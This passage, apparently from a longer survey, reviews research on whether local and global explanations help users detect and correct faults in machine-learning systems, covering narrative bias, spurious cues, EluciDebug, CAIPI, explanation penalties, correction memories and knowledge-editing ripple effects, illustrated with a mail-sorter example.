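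The predictors in this study were language models, so human users may predict better or worse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) included human participants, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same kind of test to compare models' own explanations with feature attributions put into words.

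Tools that read a model's internal activity have done less well so far. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behaviour from real conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, the model Gemma wrongly described the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. They then asked another model to predict which edits would change the behaviour, with and without output from three such tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never that one led to the other. The study did not test attribution graphs, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that following the connections inside a model might work better.

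They also point out that nobody needs to predict the effect of an edit if they can make the edit and see what happens. This is even more true for correction, because a user wants to know whether the change that an explanation points to will fix the problem. The most relevant test is therefore to make that change and run the system again. A company could do this for a sample of complaints and compare how often the first correction worked for users who had seen an explanation and for users who had not. If it worked more often for those who had seen one, the explanations would be good enough for this purpose, even if they were incomplete.

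The product could run the same test itself. If the log lists five notes behind the suggestion of Singapore, the chatbot could answer the question again without any of them. If it still suggested Singapore, the log would be incomplete. If it didn't, the chatbot could put back each note on its own. The note about the visit and the note about the hotel would each bring Singapore back, so the user would learn that she has to delete both. If no single note had this effect, the chatbot would have to try combinations.

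Five notes can be combined in 32 ways, including all of them and none. A chatbot's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so each combination needs several runs. At 30 runs each, the number Karvonen and colleagues used, the full test would take 960 answers. Most cases would need far fewer, but a company would probably still run the test only when a user complained.

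## Whether users can find faults from single cases

Suppose now that every explanation is faithful, so that whenever Alice's sorter files a message, it can show her the words that decided the folder. She still sees only the words in that message. She may not discover that the sorter misuses "Thursday", because she would have to come across a message containing the word, open the explanation, and realise that a day of the week shouldn't count.

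### How many cases it takes

If a fault affects a share q of all cases, and a user looks at n cases chosen at random, the probability that at least one of them shows the fault is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Each case has a probability of 1 − q of not showing the fault, and the user misses it only if this happens n times in a row. Rare faults take a lot of looking:

| Share of cases affected | Chance of seeing the fault in 50 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
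|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 29 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

These figures hold only if the user recognises the fault whenever she sees it. If she recognises it only half the time, the 39% falls to 22%.

Local explanations can considerably improve a user's chance of finding a fault, because a system can use a bad reason and still decide correctly. Suppose that "Thursday" occurs in one in 20 of Alice's messages but changes the folder of only one message in 200. If she checks only where her messages went, she has a 22% chance of seeing a mistake that the word caused among 50 messages. If she also reads all 50 explanations, she has a 92% chance of seeing "Thursday" count as evidence for sports. But she is unlikely to read explanations of correctly filed messages, and if she reads only the explanations of misfiled ones, her chance is 22% again.

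Users never see some mistakes. If a recommender wrongly infers that a user dislikes jazz and leaves it out, she has no recommendation to ask about, as with the stories missing from Jane's newspaper.

### When the system chooses the cases

The formula also assumes random cases, but many learning systems choose which cases to show, a method called active learning. They usually pick the cases where their predictions are least certain, because they learn most from the answers to those. With explanations added, a mail sorter might show Alice the day's message with the least certain prediction, along with the folder it proposes and the words that led to that choice. She could then correct either the folder or the reasons.

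*Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) describes a problem that arises when a model selects the cases it is uncertain about to show the user. If the model is confidently wrong about some kind of case, it never selects those cases. The user sees only cases close to what the model has already learned, watches its answers improve, and may conclude that it works well everywhere. The paper calls this narrative bias.

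Their second paper on the subject, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020), defines it as the average loss on the cases shown minus the model's true average loss:

narrative bias = (1/T) × (the sum, over rounds t = 1 to T, of L_t(x_t)) − R_T

Here x_t is the case shown in round t, and L_t(x_t) is the model's loss on it, which we can set to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. R_T is the final model's average loss over all the cases it might be given. Suppose the sorter shows Alice 20 messages and gets one wrong, for an average loss of 0.05. If it misfiles 20% of all her mail, the narrative bias is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, where a negative value means that the model looks better than it is.

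To demonstrate the problem, Popordanoska and colleagues made up a dataset of 941 blue points and 100 red ones. The red points formed 25 small clusters on a five-by-five grid, and the blue points lay everywhere else. The model had to learn a point's colour from its position, starting with five labelled points and selecting one more to be labelled at a time. At first it had detected only a few red clusters and predicted with high confidence that the rest of the area was blue. It therefore kept selecting points near the clusters it had detected, and after 140 selections it had still not selected any from the other clusters.

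They measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1, giving the rare red points as much weight as the blue ones. Over 100 rounds, the model averaged 0.52 on held-out test points. It scored 0.34 higher on the points it selected for user feedback, so a user who judged it by those points would have estimated its score at 0.86.

However, the same method made the model look worse than it was on 12 of 15 ordinary datasets, presumably because doubtful cases are harder. It made the model look better than it was on all 15 after the researchers planted clusters of serious errors in the data. Narrative bias is therefore a danger mainly for models that make clusters of confident errors. Popordanoska and colleagues say these clusters are common when one class is rare or when circumstances have changed since training. Both conditions are likely in a personal system like Alice's, because she gets little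 mail about hockey and the season ends.

Their remedy is to let the user choose the cases using a global explanation. The program fits a small decision tree that imitates the model, then turns the tree into a list of rules, usually between 5 and 30. One rule, from data on hepatitis patients, predicts death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose alkaline phosphate level is above 73. A doctor can judge a rule like this quickly. If it is wrong, she supplies a counterexample, and the program retrains the model and produces new rules. On the red and blue points, this method averaged 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the better of two methods in which the model selected the cases.

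However, the "doctor" in these experiments was a program that had access to all the right answers. In the main tests, it picked the worst rule about 90% of the time. Less attentive simulated users did nearly as well, but a simulation can't show whether a real person would recognise a bad rule. The students who edited their keyword profiles on YourNews could read every keyword and still made their recommendations worse. The rules also only approximate the model, so they may omit the fault the user is looking for.

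Popordanoska and colleagues accept that reading rules takes more effort than answering questions, and suggest combining the two. The program would normally choose cases to ask the user about, but would show its rules when she asked for them or when her answers stopped making much difference.

In everyday products, narrative bias arises if the program gives Alice a list of doubtful messages to review and she takes them as a fair sample. It doesn't arise if she asks for an explanation because she has noticed a mistake, since she notices confident mistakes as easily as doubtful ones.

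### Recognising a bad reason

A user who sees a bad reason may still mistake it for a good one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find a spurious cue when they don't know what to look for. They planted such cues in the data used to train image models. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could recognise this group by the tag instead of the bones. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to an image changed its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

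They tried three types of explanation:

- heat maps, which are feature attributions for the pixels of an image
- concept scores, which measure how much an idea that someone has chosen in advance, such as "stripes", affects the answer
- lists of the training images that most influenced the answer

Heat maps for a faulty model usually marked the tag when an image contained it, but they did much worse with the blur. They also tended to mark the tag when the model did not rely on it. On the X-ray task, Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity for four heat map methods ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty models and from 0.46 to 0.61 for sound ones.

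They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. Participants said how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These were the median answers for faulty models:

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
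|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation was effective for people who had no warning. That may be slightly too harsh, because explanations lowered these people's median rating of faulty models from 4 to 3. Those who saw heat maps or concept scores gave sound models a 4, so they noticed some difference. But a user who only doubts a model does not know what to correct. The only group that rejected the faulty models had both a warning and concept scores, and software can score a concept only after someone has thought of it.

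The explanations are partly at fault, since a heat map that marks an unused tag is not faithful. Alice also has an easier task than these participants because her explanations are words, and "Thursday" is much easier to notice than a blurred background. However, she might remember that the pool's organiser writes on Thursdays and decide that the word is a sensible cue. Spurious cues are right often enough for the model to have learned them, so users can usually think of a justification for them.

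Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more evidence of spurious cues than people can see. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to teach the classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. On pictures of simple shapes, where guessing would have been right 50% of the time, it was right this often:

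| Explanation | Accuracy, depending on the cue |
|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% |
| Concept scores | 71–74% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% |

When the explanations were influential training images, the classifier did much better than chance even on pictures that did not contain the cue. This is good evidence that a fault can leave traces in explanations of cases it does not affect. But the classifier had learned from dozens of models with the same cue, which gave it information about the fault that the unwarned participants lacked. A company with many similar models might be able to build such a detector, but Alice has only one sorter, and nobody has told her what a faulty one looks like.

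### Comparing local and global explanations

Experiments offer only weak evidence that people find more faults when they can also see a global explanation, though we might expect this given how much single cases leave out.

In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021) studied a recommender of computer science papers. Its local explanations listed two to four terms that had led to a recommendation. Its global explanation listed the 80 terms most important to the user's feed, and the user could search for any of 15,000 terms. In the first of two main studies, 30 researchers tried to improve a feed on a topic of their own. Half used both types of explanation together, and half used each type in turn. Those who used both together were more confident that they could explain how the system should change, but no difference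 in this study remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants' comments suggest that global and local explanations have different uses. One person saw in the global list that the feed favoured a particular author, and reduced that author's weight. Another used a local explanation to find out why the system had recommended an unexpectedly interesting paper.

The second study tested directly whether another 30 people could find faults. One feed was supposed to cover misinformation on social media, but the recommender had narrowed the topic to misinformation about the coronavirus. The relevant papers it recommended looked fine, but it wrongly ranked papers about other misinformation near the bottom. The global list revealed the problem because it contained the term "covid", while people with only local explanations had to compare several of them to see what the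 system was favouring.

Even so, people with the global list were not significantly better at predicting which paper the recommender would wrongly rank last. They answered faster for this feed than people who had both types of explanation, but a follow-up with time limits found no clear advantage for either type. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Researchers are also good at judging a paper from its title, so they may not have needed much help.

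Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, found a much larger effect, and it favoured local explanations. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures as a zebra. The explanations scored concepts such as stripes and the shape of a horse. One group saw these scores for zebras in general, another also saw them for each picture, and a third saw no explanations. Their predictions were right this often:

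| Explanation | All pictures | Pictures the classifier got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 68% |
| Global | 65% | 68% |
| Global and local | 82% | 74% |

The last column matters most for finding faults, but it covers only 11 pictures, and the improvement from 68% to 74% was not statistically significant. The test also favored local explanations, because participants saw an explanation of the same decision they had to predict. A high score for stripes almost revealed the answer. A real user already knows what the system decided and wants to know what it will do next time. Mayne and colleagues' test of language models was better in this respect, because its questions were about a second, similar case.

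We can't tell from the zebra study whether the global explanations contributed to the 82%, since no group saw only local ones. Schrouff and colleagues also point out that questions about individual pictures, many of them unusual, may not have been a fair test of global explanations.

### The illusion of understanding

People may stop looking for faults because they believe they already understand the system. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, gave people explanations of small decision trees that predict heart disease, and analysed the answers of 49 of them. A local explanation stated the one rule that applied to the patient. A global explanation listed every rule that leads to a prediction of high risk. Participants rated whether they now understood how the model would behave for another patient.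 They also marked which of the patient's features were important to the model, and the researchers compared these answers with the features in the explanation:

| Explanation | Rating of own understanding (0 to 1) | Features marked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Local, easy | 0.71 | 7% |
| Local, hard | 0.67 | 13% |
| Global, easy | 0.72 | 19% |
| Global, hard | 0.74 | 30% |

Participants rated the global explanation highest, although they misread it most. This casts doubt on the view that users need only be able to read the whole model. But a global explanation mentions more features, so there are more chances for error. Many participants confused the different measures of cholesterol, and many left out features that appeared in clauses such as "even if the patient is not a heavy smoker". Clearer wording might prevent some of these errors.

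The 7% error rate for local explanations shows only that people correctly read the rule in front of them, not that they knew the rest of the tree. In the easy version, the tree had six possible outcomes, and people had seen how the model reached one of them. They still rated their agreement at 0.71 with the statement that they understood how the model would treat someone else.

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) created a fault that should have been easy to find. They gave systems that answer questions about pictures some of the pictures in greyscale. The 160 participants saw every picture in colour, along with the system's answer, and half of them also saw its explanation. Asked which season a photograph showed, one system answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry, although it had received the photograph in greyscale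 and could not have seen that anything was green.

The researchers used only greyscale pictures that had led to wrong answers. For these, participants who saw no explanations rated the systems' ability to recognise colours at 1.7 to 1.8 out of 5 on average, depending on the system and the set of pictures. Participants who saw explanations rated it at 1.9 to 2.4. Explanations also raised the ratings for recognising shapes and materials and for overall competence.

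These explanations were not faithful, because they mentioned colours that the systems could not see, so the result does not count against accurate explanations. The ratings also stayed low, so participants were not completely fooled. Each person judged a mixture of systems, with and without colour, and could not get to know one of them as a regular user would. The study is still a reason not to rely on users to notice when an explanation can't be true. Sieker and colleagues did not test general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write more fluently and may therefore be more convincing when they are wrong.

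### Faults that need a view across cases

How much a user can learn from single cases depends on the fault:

| Fault | Can one explained case expose it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A false record, such as the wrong home town | Yes, if the explanation cites it | A list of stored records |
| An irrelevant cue, such as "Thursday" | Yes, if the user opens the explanation and finds the cue odd | A list of the strongest cues |
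| A sensible cue with too much weight, such as "meeting" | Only in part, since it may be right in most other cases | A count of its successes and failures |
| A true fact that the system uses too often | No, because each use may look reasonable | A count of how often the system uses it |
| A wrong omission, such as jazz that never appears | No | A sample of what the system rejected |
| Unequal treatment of different people | Rarely | A comparison between users |

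Designers can provide much of this wider view without making anyone read the whole model, by adding up the local explanations in a decision log. For each message, Alice's sorter could record which words decided the folder, meaning that it would have chosen a different folder without them. It could also record whether she later moved the message. After 1,000 messages, part of the summary might look like this invented example:

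| Deciding word | Messages it decided | Messages Alice moved |
|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | 80 | 10 |
| "budget" | 60 | 1 |
| "playoffs" | 25 | 0 |
| "Thursday" | 5 | 4 |

If Alice had seen the four "Thursday" mistakes separately over several months, she might not have connected them. The summary shows her that the word usually leads to a wrong decision. It also shows that "meeting" causes more mistakes than "Thursday" but leads to the right decision seven times out of eight, so she would probably want to remove "Thursday" and only weaken "meeting".

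The log can also shorten the search for rare faults. Alice would need to look at 299 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of her mail. If the program instead grouped messages by the word that decided their folder, and there were 60 such words, she could see every deciding word in the log by looking at 60 messages, one from each group. These would include words for which the sorter's confidence was high.

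A chatbot's log would have a row for each stored memory. A user couldn't spot a problem from one mention of her home town, but she would see it if the log showed that this memory had changed 40 of her last 50 replies. The company could get these counts by rerunning a sample of replies without the memory.

This kind of log has gaps too. Like the two notes about Singapore, "hockey" and "playoffs" may each be enough alone, and the sorter would then record neither as the deciding word. The counts also depend on Alice moving misfiled messages. If she never opens the "sports" folder, every mistake in it counts as a success, so the program would occasionally have to show her a few random messages from it.

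Finally, a log covers only past decisions. The sorter might have an equally misleading ratio for "playoff-style", a phrase that Alice's project team is about to adopt for its budget reviews. She could find that ratio today in the sorter's full list, but it won't appear in the log until it has determined where a message goes.

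## Whether a correction to one decision reaches the right others

Suppose Alice has read why her sorter filed Bob's message about the hockey pool under "project" and decides that the word "meeting" should not count. She sets its ratio to 1:1. The odds for "project" fall from 2.5 to 2 × 1/8 × 1 = 0.25, so the probability of "sports" is now 80%.

The next day, a colleague invites her to a meeting about the project's busy season. Only the words "meeting" and "season" are evidence for one folder over the other, and "season" counts 3:1 for "sports". Before the correction, the odds for "project" would have been 10 × 1/3 = 3.3, a probability of 77%. Now the odds are 1/3, a probability of 25%, and the invitation goes to "sports".

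Carry-over is wanted when a correction also fixes other decisions that were wrong for the same reason, such as the next message about a hockey meeting. It is unwanted when the correction spoils decisions that were right. Alice could have fixed Bob's message in several ways, and each has a different carry-over:

| Correction | Next message like Bob's: probability of "sports" | Project invitation: probability of "project" |
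|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 77% |
| Make "meeting" neutral | 80% | 25% |
| Weaken "meeting" to 3.5:1 | 53% | 54% |
| Strengthen "hockey" to 25:1 | 56% | 77% |
| Drag Bob's message to "sports" | 56% | 63% |

Weakening "meeting" gets both messages right only if the new ratio is between 3:1 and 4:1, which Alice is unlikely to guess. Strengthening "hockey" doesn't affect the invitation, but if Bob writes about a budget with a "hockey stick" curve, the odds for "project" drop from 2 × 6 × 1/8 = 1.5 to 2 × 6 × 1/25 = 0.48, and the message goes to the wrong folder.

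The last row uses the word counts from before Alice undid her mistake, with "Bob" assumed to have appeared three times in project mail and once in sports mail. Dragging the message adds one to the sports count of every word in it. The ratio for "meeting" falls to (9 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 5:1, which is what Alice wants. The ratio for "Bob" also falls, from 2:1 to 4:3, though she had no objection to how that word was weighted. In a larger mailbox, where "meeting" had appeared 99 times in project mail and nine times in sports mail, its ratio would fall only from 10:1 to 9.1:1, and the next message like Bob's would still go to "project".

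### EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug so that people without technical training could make such corrections. They wanted the program to explain its predictions to the user, and the user to correct the program by changing the explanation. They argued that an explanation should be faithful and complete without overwhelming the user. The user should be able to act on it directly and reverse any change, and the program should apply every correction and show its effects, however small.

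A panel next to each message explained the predicted folder with a word cloud, in which larger words had more influence, and a bar chart of the folder sizes. A chart below it showed every word the model used, with one bar per folder for each word. The user could drag a bar up or down, remove a word, or add one. As she typed a new word, the program showed how many messages contained it. After each change, arrows showed which predictions had become more or less certain, and a grey background marked the messages that had switched folders. She could immediately see how a correction affected other messages, and she could undo as many steps as she liked.

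The model began with only the ten most informative words to keep the chart short. In preliminary tests, using 50 words had not made the model more accurate.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the program on 77 people with little or no experience of programming. The task was to sort messages from two internet discussion groups, one about hockey and one about baseball. The model started with ten labelled messages and had 1,185 more to sort, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, in which they could only label messages.

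| Average per participant | Labels only | Explanations and word controls |
|---|---|---|
| Messages viewed | 296 | 151 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added | | 34.5 |
| Words removed | | 8.2 |
| Word weights adjusted | | 18.3 |
| F1 with the short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 when all words served as features | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With the short list, people who could correct words got a better model than people who could not, with about a quarter as many labels. Each of their actions improved the model about twice as much, and they scored 52% higher on a test of how it worked.

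The result reverses in the last row. After the experiment, Kulesza and colleagues retrained the models on every word in the messages that each person had labelled. The retraining ignored people's corrections to words, so the row compares the effect of 182 labels with that of 47. With all words available, the 47 labels alone gave a score of 0.87, slightly more than the 0.85 the same people had achieved with both labels and their own choice of words. The word corrections may have helped mainly because the model started with so few words.

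Word controls still have an advantage when examples are scarce. Alice can't label 182 messages from Bob, for instance, because he has not written that many. For the same number of actions, people who could only label messages never did better than those who had word controls.

The study is better evidence for a short, readable model with good controls than for explanations of single decisions. Participants could read the panel about an individual message but could not edit it, and they made all word corrections in the chart of all the words the model used. Some may have noticed a bad word in the panel and then removed it in the chart, but the experiment cannot isolate the panel's effect because it compared people who had both explanations and word controls with people who had neither.

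A large neural network has no such chart. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) distinguishes three ways of using people's corrections: changing the model's parameters directly, as in EluciDebug, changing the training data, and changing the training procedure. The last two can work even if nobody can interpret the model.

### Corrections as extra training examples

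Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turned corrections into training data. Their method, CAIPI, repeats five steps:

1. The program picks a case that the model is unsure about.
2. It shows the user the model's prediction, with an explanation from LIME.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right answer. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts of the case that should not matter.
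4. For each marked part, the program makes a few copies of the case in which it replaces that part with something random and keeps the answer.
5. It adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model.

If a model recognises a wolf by the snow behind it, for example, the copies show the same wolf against random backgrounds. The method suits models that learn whatever separates one class from another, but it would do little for Alice's sorter, which only counts words. Each copy of a sports message with "Thursday" removed would leave the count for "Thursday" unchanged and add one to the count of every other word in the message.

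Teso and Kersting tested the copies on a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories, each with a grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square gave away the category, while in the test pictures it was random. The published version of the paper, *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, gives these results for a small neural network:

| Correction | Accuracy on test pictures |
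|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| One copy of each training picture | 82% |
| Three copies | 85% |
| Five copies | 86% |
| A penalty on wrong reasons instead of copies | 85% |

These are large improvements, but the researchers used a program to mark the square as irrelevant in every training picture. The experiment therefore shows what happens if someone corrects the same fault thousands of times, but Alice wants to correct it only once.

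Another of their experiments is more informative about whether corrections carry over to other decisions. It used small coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules, one about the colours of the corners and one about the top row. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so no number of correct labels could distinguish between the rules. But when the simulated user marked pixels as irrelevant according to one of the rules, the model moved towards that rule. This worked only for a type of model that favours rules with few features, and the corrections had little effect on another type. How well a user's corrections carry over can therefore depend on the type of model, a technical choice that she knows nothing about.

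The simulated users also marked every irrelevant part and never made a mistake. The only human participants were 17 students, who watched a program learn to classify black-and-white images in three sessions with the same predictions. Six students believed that the program had learned the right rule when they saw no explanations. Eleven believed it when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels, and only two did when the explanations kept highlighting wrong ones. The explanations helped these students judge whether a model still needed correcting, but the study did not test whether they could correct it.

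### Penalising wrong reasons

The penalty in the last row of the clothing results comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Training normally reduces a model's loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. Ross and colleagues added a term for wrong reasons:

loss = the sum, over cases n and classes k, of −y_nk log ŷ_nk

+ λ₁ × the sum, over cases n and features d, of (A_nd × s_nd)²

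+ λ₂ × the sum of the squared weights

In the first line, y_nk is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to that class. In the second, A_nd is 1 if someone has marked feature d as irrelevant in case n and 0 otherwise. The slope s_nd measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in that feature. It is the derivative, with respect to the feature, of the sum of log ŷ_nk over all classes. If nobody marks anything, the second line is zero and training goes on as usual. If someone marks a feature, the model can reduce its loss by responding less to it, and halving the slope cuts the penalty to a quarter. The third line is a standard penalty on large weights.

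They tried this on handwritten digits with grey squares like those in the clothing pictures. Their network got 96% of test digits right after training on ordinary images, but only 55% after training on images whose squares indicated the correct digit. With the squares marked as irrelevant, it did as well as it had after training on ordinary images.

Ross and colleagues also looked at how many corrections they needed. On coloured images with two possible rules, from which Teso and Kersting later took theirs, the network always learned the rule about corners. To make it switch to the other rule, they had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training step included some of the marked images, 50 were enough to change how the network classified everything else, which is a good example of wanted carry-over.

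A_nd has a separate value for each case because a feature can matter in one case and not in another. Alice could mark "meeting" as irrelevant in Bob's message but not in her project mail. The model would still have to learn from her examples how to tell the two kinds of message apart.

Someone also has to choose λ₁, which sets the strength of the corrections. If it is too high, the model fails to learn the answers and does no better than guessing. Developers usually choose the value that gives the best accuracy on spare data, but this fails if those data contain the same spurious cue, because a model that ignores the cue will score worse. Ross and colleagues recommend making the two terms roughly equal in size. The penalty now has many variations, and Teso and colleagues report a comparison in which none was best on every test.

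*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) lets the user choose how far a correction reaches. The user can tell a text classifier to ignore a word in one sentence or in every sentence that contains it, and the program retrains the model with a penalty. In tests with simulated feedback, corrections to individual sentences raised the accuracy of a model that judged whether film reviews were positive from 82% to about 94% on longer film reviews from another source. On restaurant reviews, its accuracy rose from 89% to between 92% and 94%, depending on the form of the penalty.

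Corrections that applied to a word in every sentence had mixed results. In this test, a simulated user told a hate speech detector to ignore the names of groups, such as "muslims", wherever they appeared. On three outside datasets, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.3 percentage points to a gain of 3. This is not surprising, because a group's name is not evidence of hatred in most sentences, but a classifier may need it to recognise an attack on that group. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison between the two kinds of correction.

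### Whether the content of a correction matters

*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) challenges the assumption that a model that improves after people correct its reasons is now using better ones. It examines models that answer questions about pictures but often guess from the question alone, for example by answering "yellow" whenever someone asks about a banana. Two methods, HINT and SCR, use people's markings of the relevant parts of each picture to make the model look there. On a test in which such guesses often fail, the methods raised accuracy from 40% to 48% and 49%.

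The researchers then replaced the human markings with irrelevant or random ones, and accuracy improved by a similar amount. This happened even when they chose new random regions in every round of training, which left the model no consistent set to learn from. Any such interference probably stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. That would also explain why, with the human markings, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to 74% with HINT and 76% with SCR.

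*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that such tests are unfair to the methods. Many questions concern things that are missing from the model's visual input, so looking in the right place can't help. The markings may also be poor. One common procedure counts an object as relevant if it overlaps the right area, which gives an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question in one dataset. Matching objects by what they are gives only 2.6, so more than half of the objects marked as relevant were wrong.

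The coloured images are better evidence that the content of a correction can matter, because the rule the model learned depended on which pixels the corrections marked. Random markings could not have had this effect. But better accuracy does not prove that the content mattered. A company that wants to know whether its users' corrections carry over should also train a copy of its model on random corrections and see whether that copy improves as much.

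### Remembering corrections

A system can also leave its model unchanged and store corrections in a separate memory. TeachMe, a question-answering program described in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022), works this way. When asked whether a magnet can attract a penny, it answered yes, on the grounds that magnets attract magnetic metals and pennies are made of magnetic metal. The user objected that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe tried again, this time giving the reason that magnets attract copper, which the user marked as false. The program then answered correctly and stored both corrections as sentences.

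When someone asks a new question, TeachMe searches its memory for up to five sentences that share words with the question. It looks for arguments that start from each sentence, and one that starts from none of them, then chooses the answer with the best-scoring argument. After the conversation about the penny, it could also correctly answer that a magnet won't attract a copper pan.

In a small experiment, eight people from the researchers' own organisation corrected TeachMe's answers to five questions, which took them 19 minutes on average. The researchers then tested TeachMe on 26 other questions that depended on the same five scientific facts, and its score rose from 38% to 55%. Of the 208 answers (26 for each person), 41 changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Few studies of corrections measure wanted and unwanted carry-over directly, as this one does. The ratio is encouraging,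 but the conditions were favourable because the researchers had chosen test questions that shared facts with the corrected ones.

One of the spoiled answers shows how a true correction can do harm. A user had taught TeachMe that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate. TeachMe was later asked which of several things uses gills to breathe water. It had previously answered "salmon", but now it retrieved the irrelevant sentence about magnetic patterns, which changed the scores of its arguments just enough to make it answer "penguins".

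More often, the correction didn't arrive at all. In a larger test with simulated users, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The right fact was in memory, but the search did not find it | 54% |
| Nobody had taught it the right fact | 24% |
| It found the fact but built a bad argument | 12% |
| It built a good argument but scored another one higher | 10% |

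The same thing could happen to a user who tells a chatbot "I'm back home from Singapore". If the chatbot searched its notes for words shared with the user's question, "Where should I eat tonight?" would not retrieve that note. Her correction would be recorded accurately but would have no effect on the decision she cared about.

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) applies a similar memory to concept bottleneck models. A user can correct the score a model gives one of its named concepts, for example by telling it that a restaurant review does not say the food is overpriced. Normally this changes only the decision about that review. The paper adds one memory of past mistakes and another of people's corrections. If a new case is close enough to a past mistake, the system can warn the user or reapply the old correction automatically.

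A threshold sets how close another case must be for a correction to reach it. Suppose the user corrects the model's decision about a review that calls the meal "worth the price". In an invented measure of distance, a review that says "well worth the price" is 1 away and one that says "not worth the price" is 2 away. With a threshold of 0.5, the correction reaches neither. With 1.5, it reaches only the review that needs it. With 2.5, it reaches both, and the model now misses a genuine complaint. There may not always be a threshold that works, because two reviews that are nearly identical by the model's own measure may mean opposite things to a reader.

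### Changing a fact inside a language model

Sometimes the error is in the language model itself. For example, it may name a football club's former manager when asked who manages the club now. Methods known as knowledge editing or model editing change some of the model's weights so that it gives a new answer. After the edit, the model should also correctly say which country the current manager comes from, and its answer about the club's stadium should stay the same.

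*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that follow from it. Prominent editing methods often changed the answer to the original question but left related answers inconsistent with it. The test covers only a small fraction of the possible consequences and goes no further than two steps from the edited fact, so it may understate the problem.

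Edits can also change things they should leave alone. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to how a model stores facts. Two facts that seem unrelated to a person may have similar internal representations, and an edit to one then disturbs the other. These unwanted changes are very hard for a user to predict, since she would naturally check the facts that seem related to the edit. Researchers are still working on the problem, most recently in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

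*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where a model stores a fact with where edits to that fact work best, and found that the storage location is a poor guide to the best place to edit. Tracing methods can identify the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact, and researchers had often confirmed such results by editing those layers and seeing the answer change. As the paper points out, this doesn't show whether edits work better where the trace is stronger, or whether editing some other layer would work just as well. An explanation can therefore be correct about how a model reached its answer without showing what to change.

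A user can correct a chatbot's saved note about her home town without such an edit. She changes the sentence, and the model can work out the new country and time zone from it. But Dalvi Mishra and colleagues warn that the effects of adding a sentence to a model's input are not fully predictable either, as the question about gills showed.

### Showing users how far a correction reaches

Correcting one decision after another may make a system worse, a danger some researchers call a local decision pitfall. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni explain that each correction improves the prediction in front of the user, but together the corrections lower overall accuracy. They also report that people tend to correct the few factors that surprise them most and ignore the others, and that people without technical training are bad at setting weights. Alice did much the same when she decided that "meeting" should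 count for nothing.

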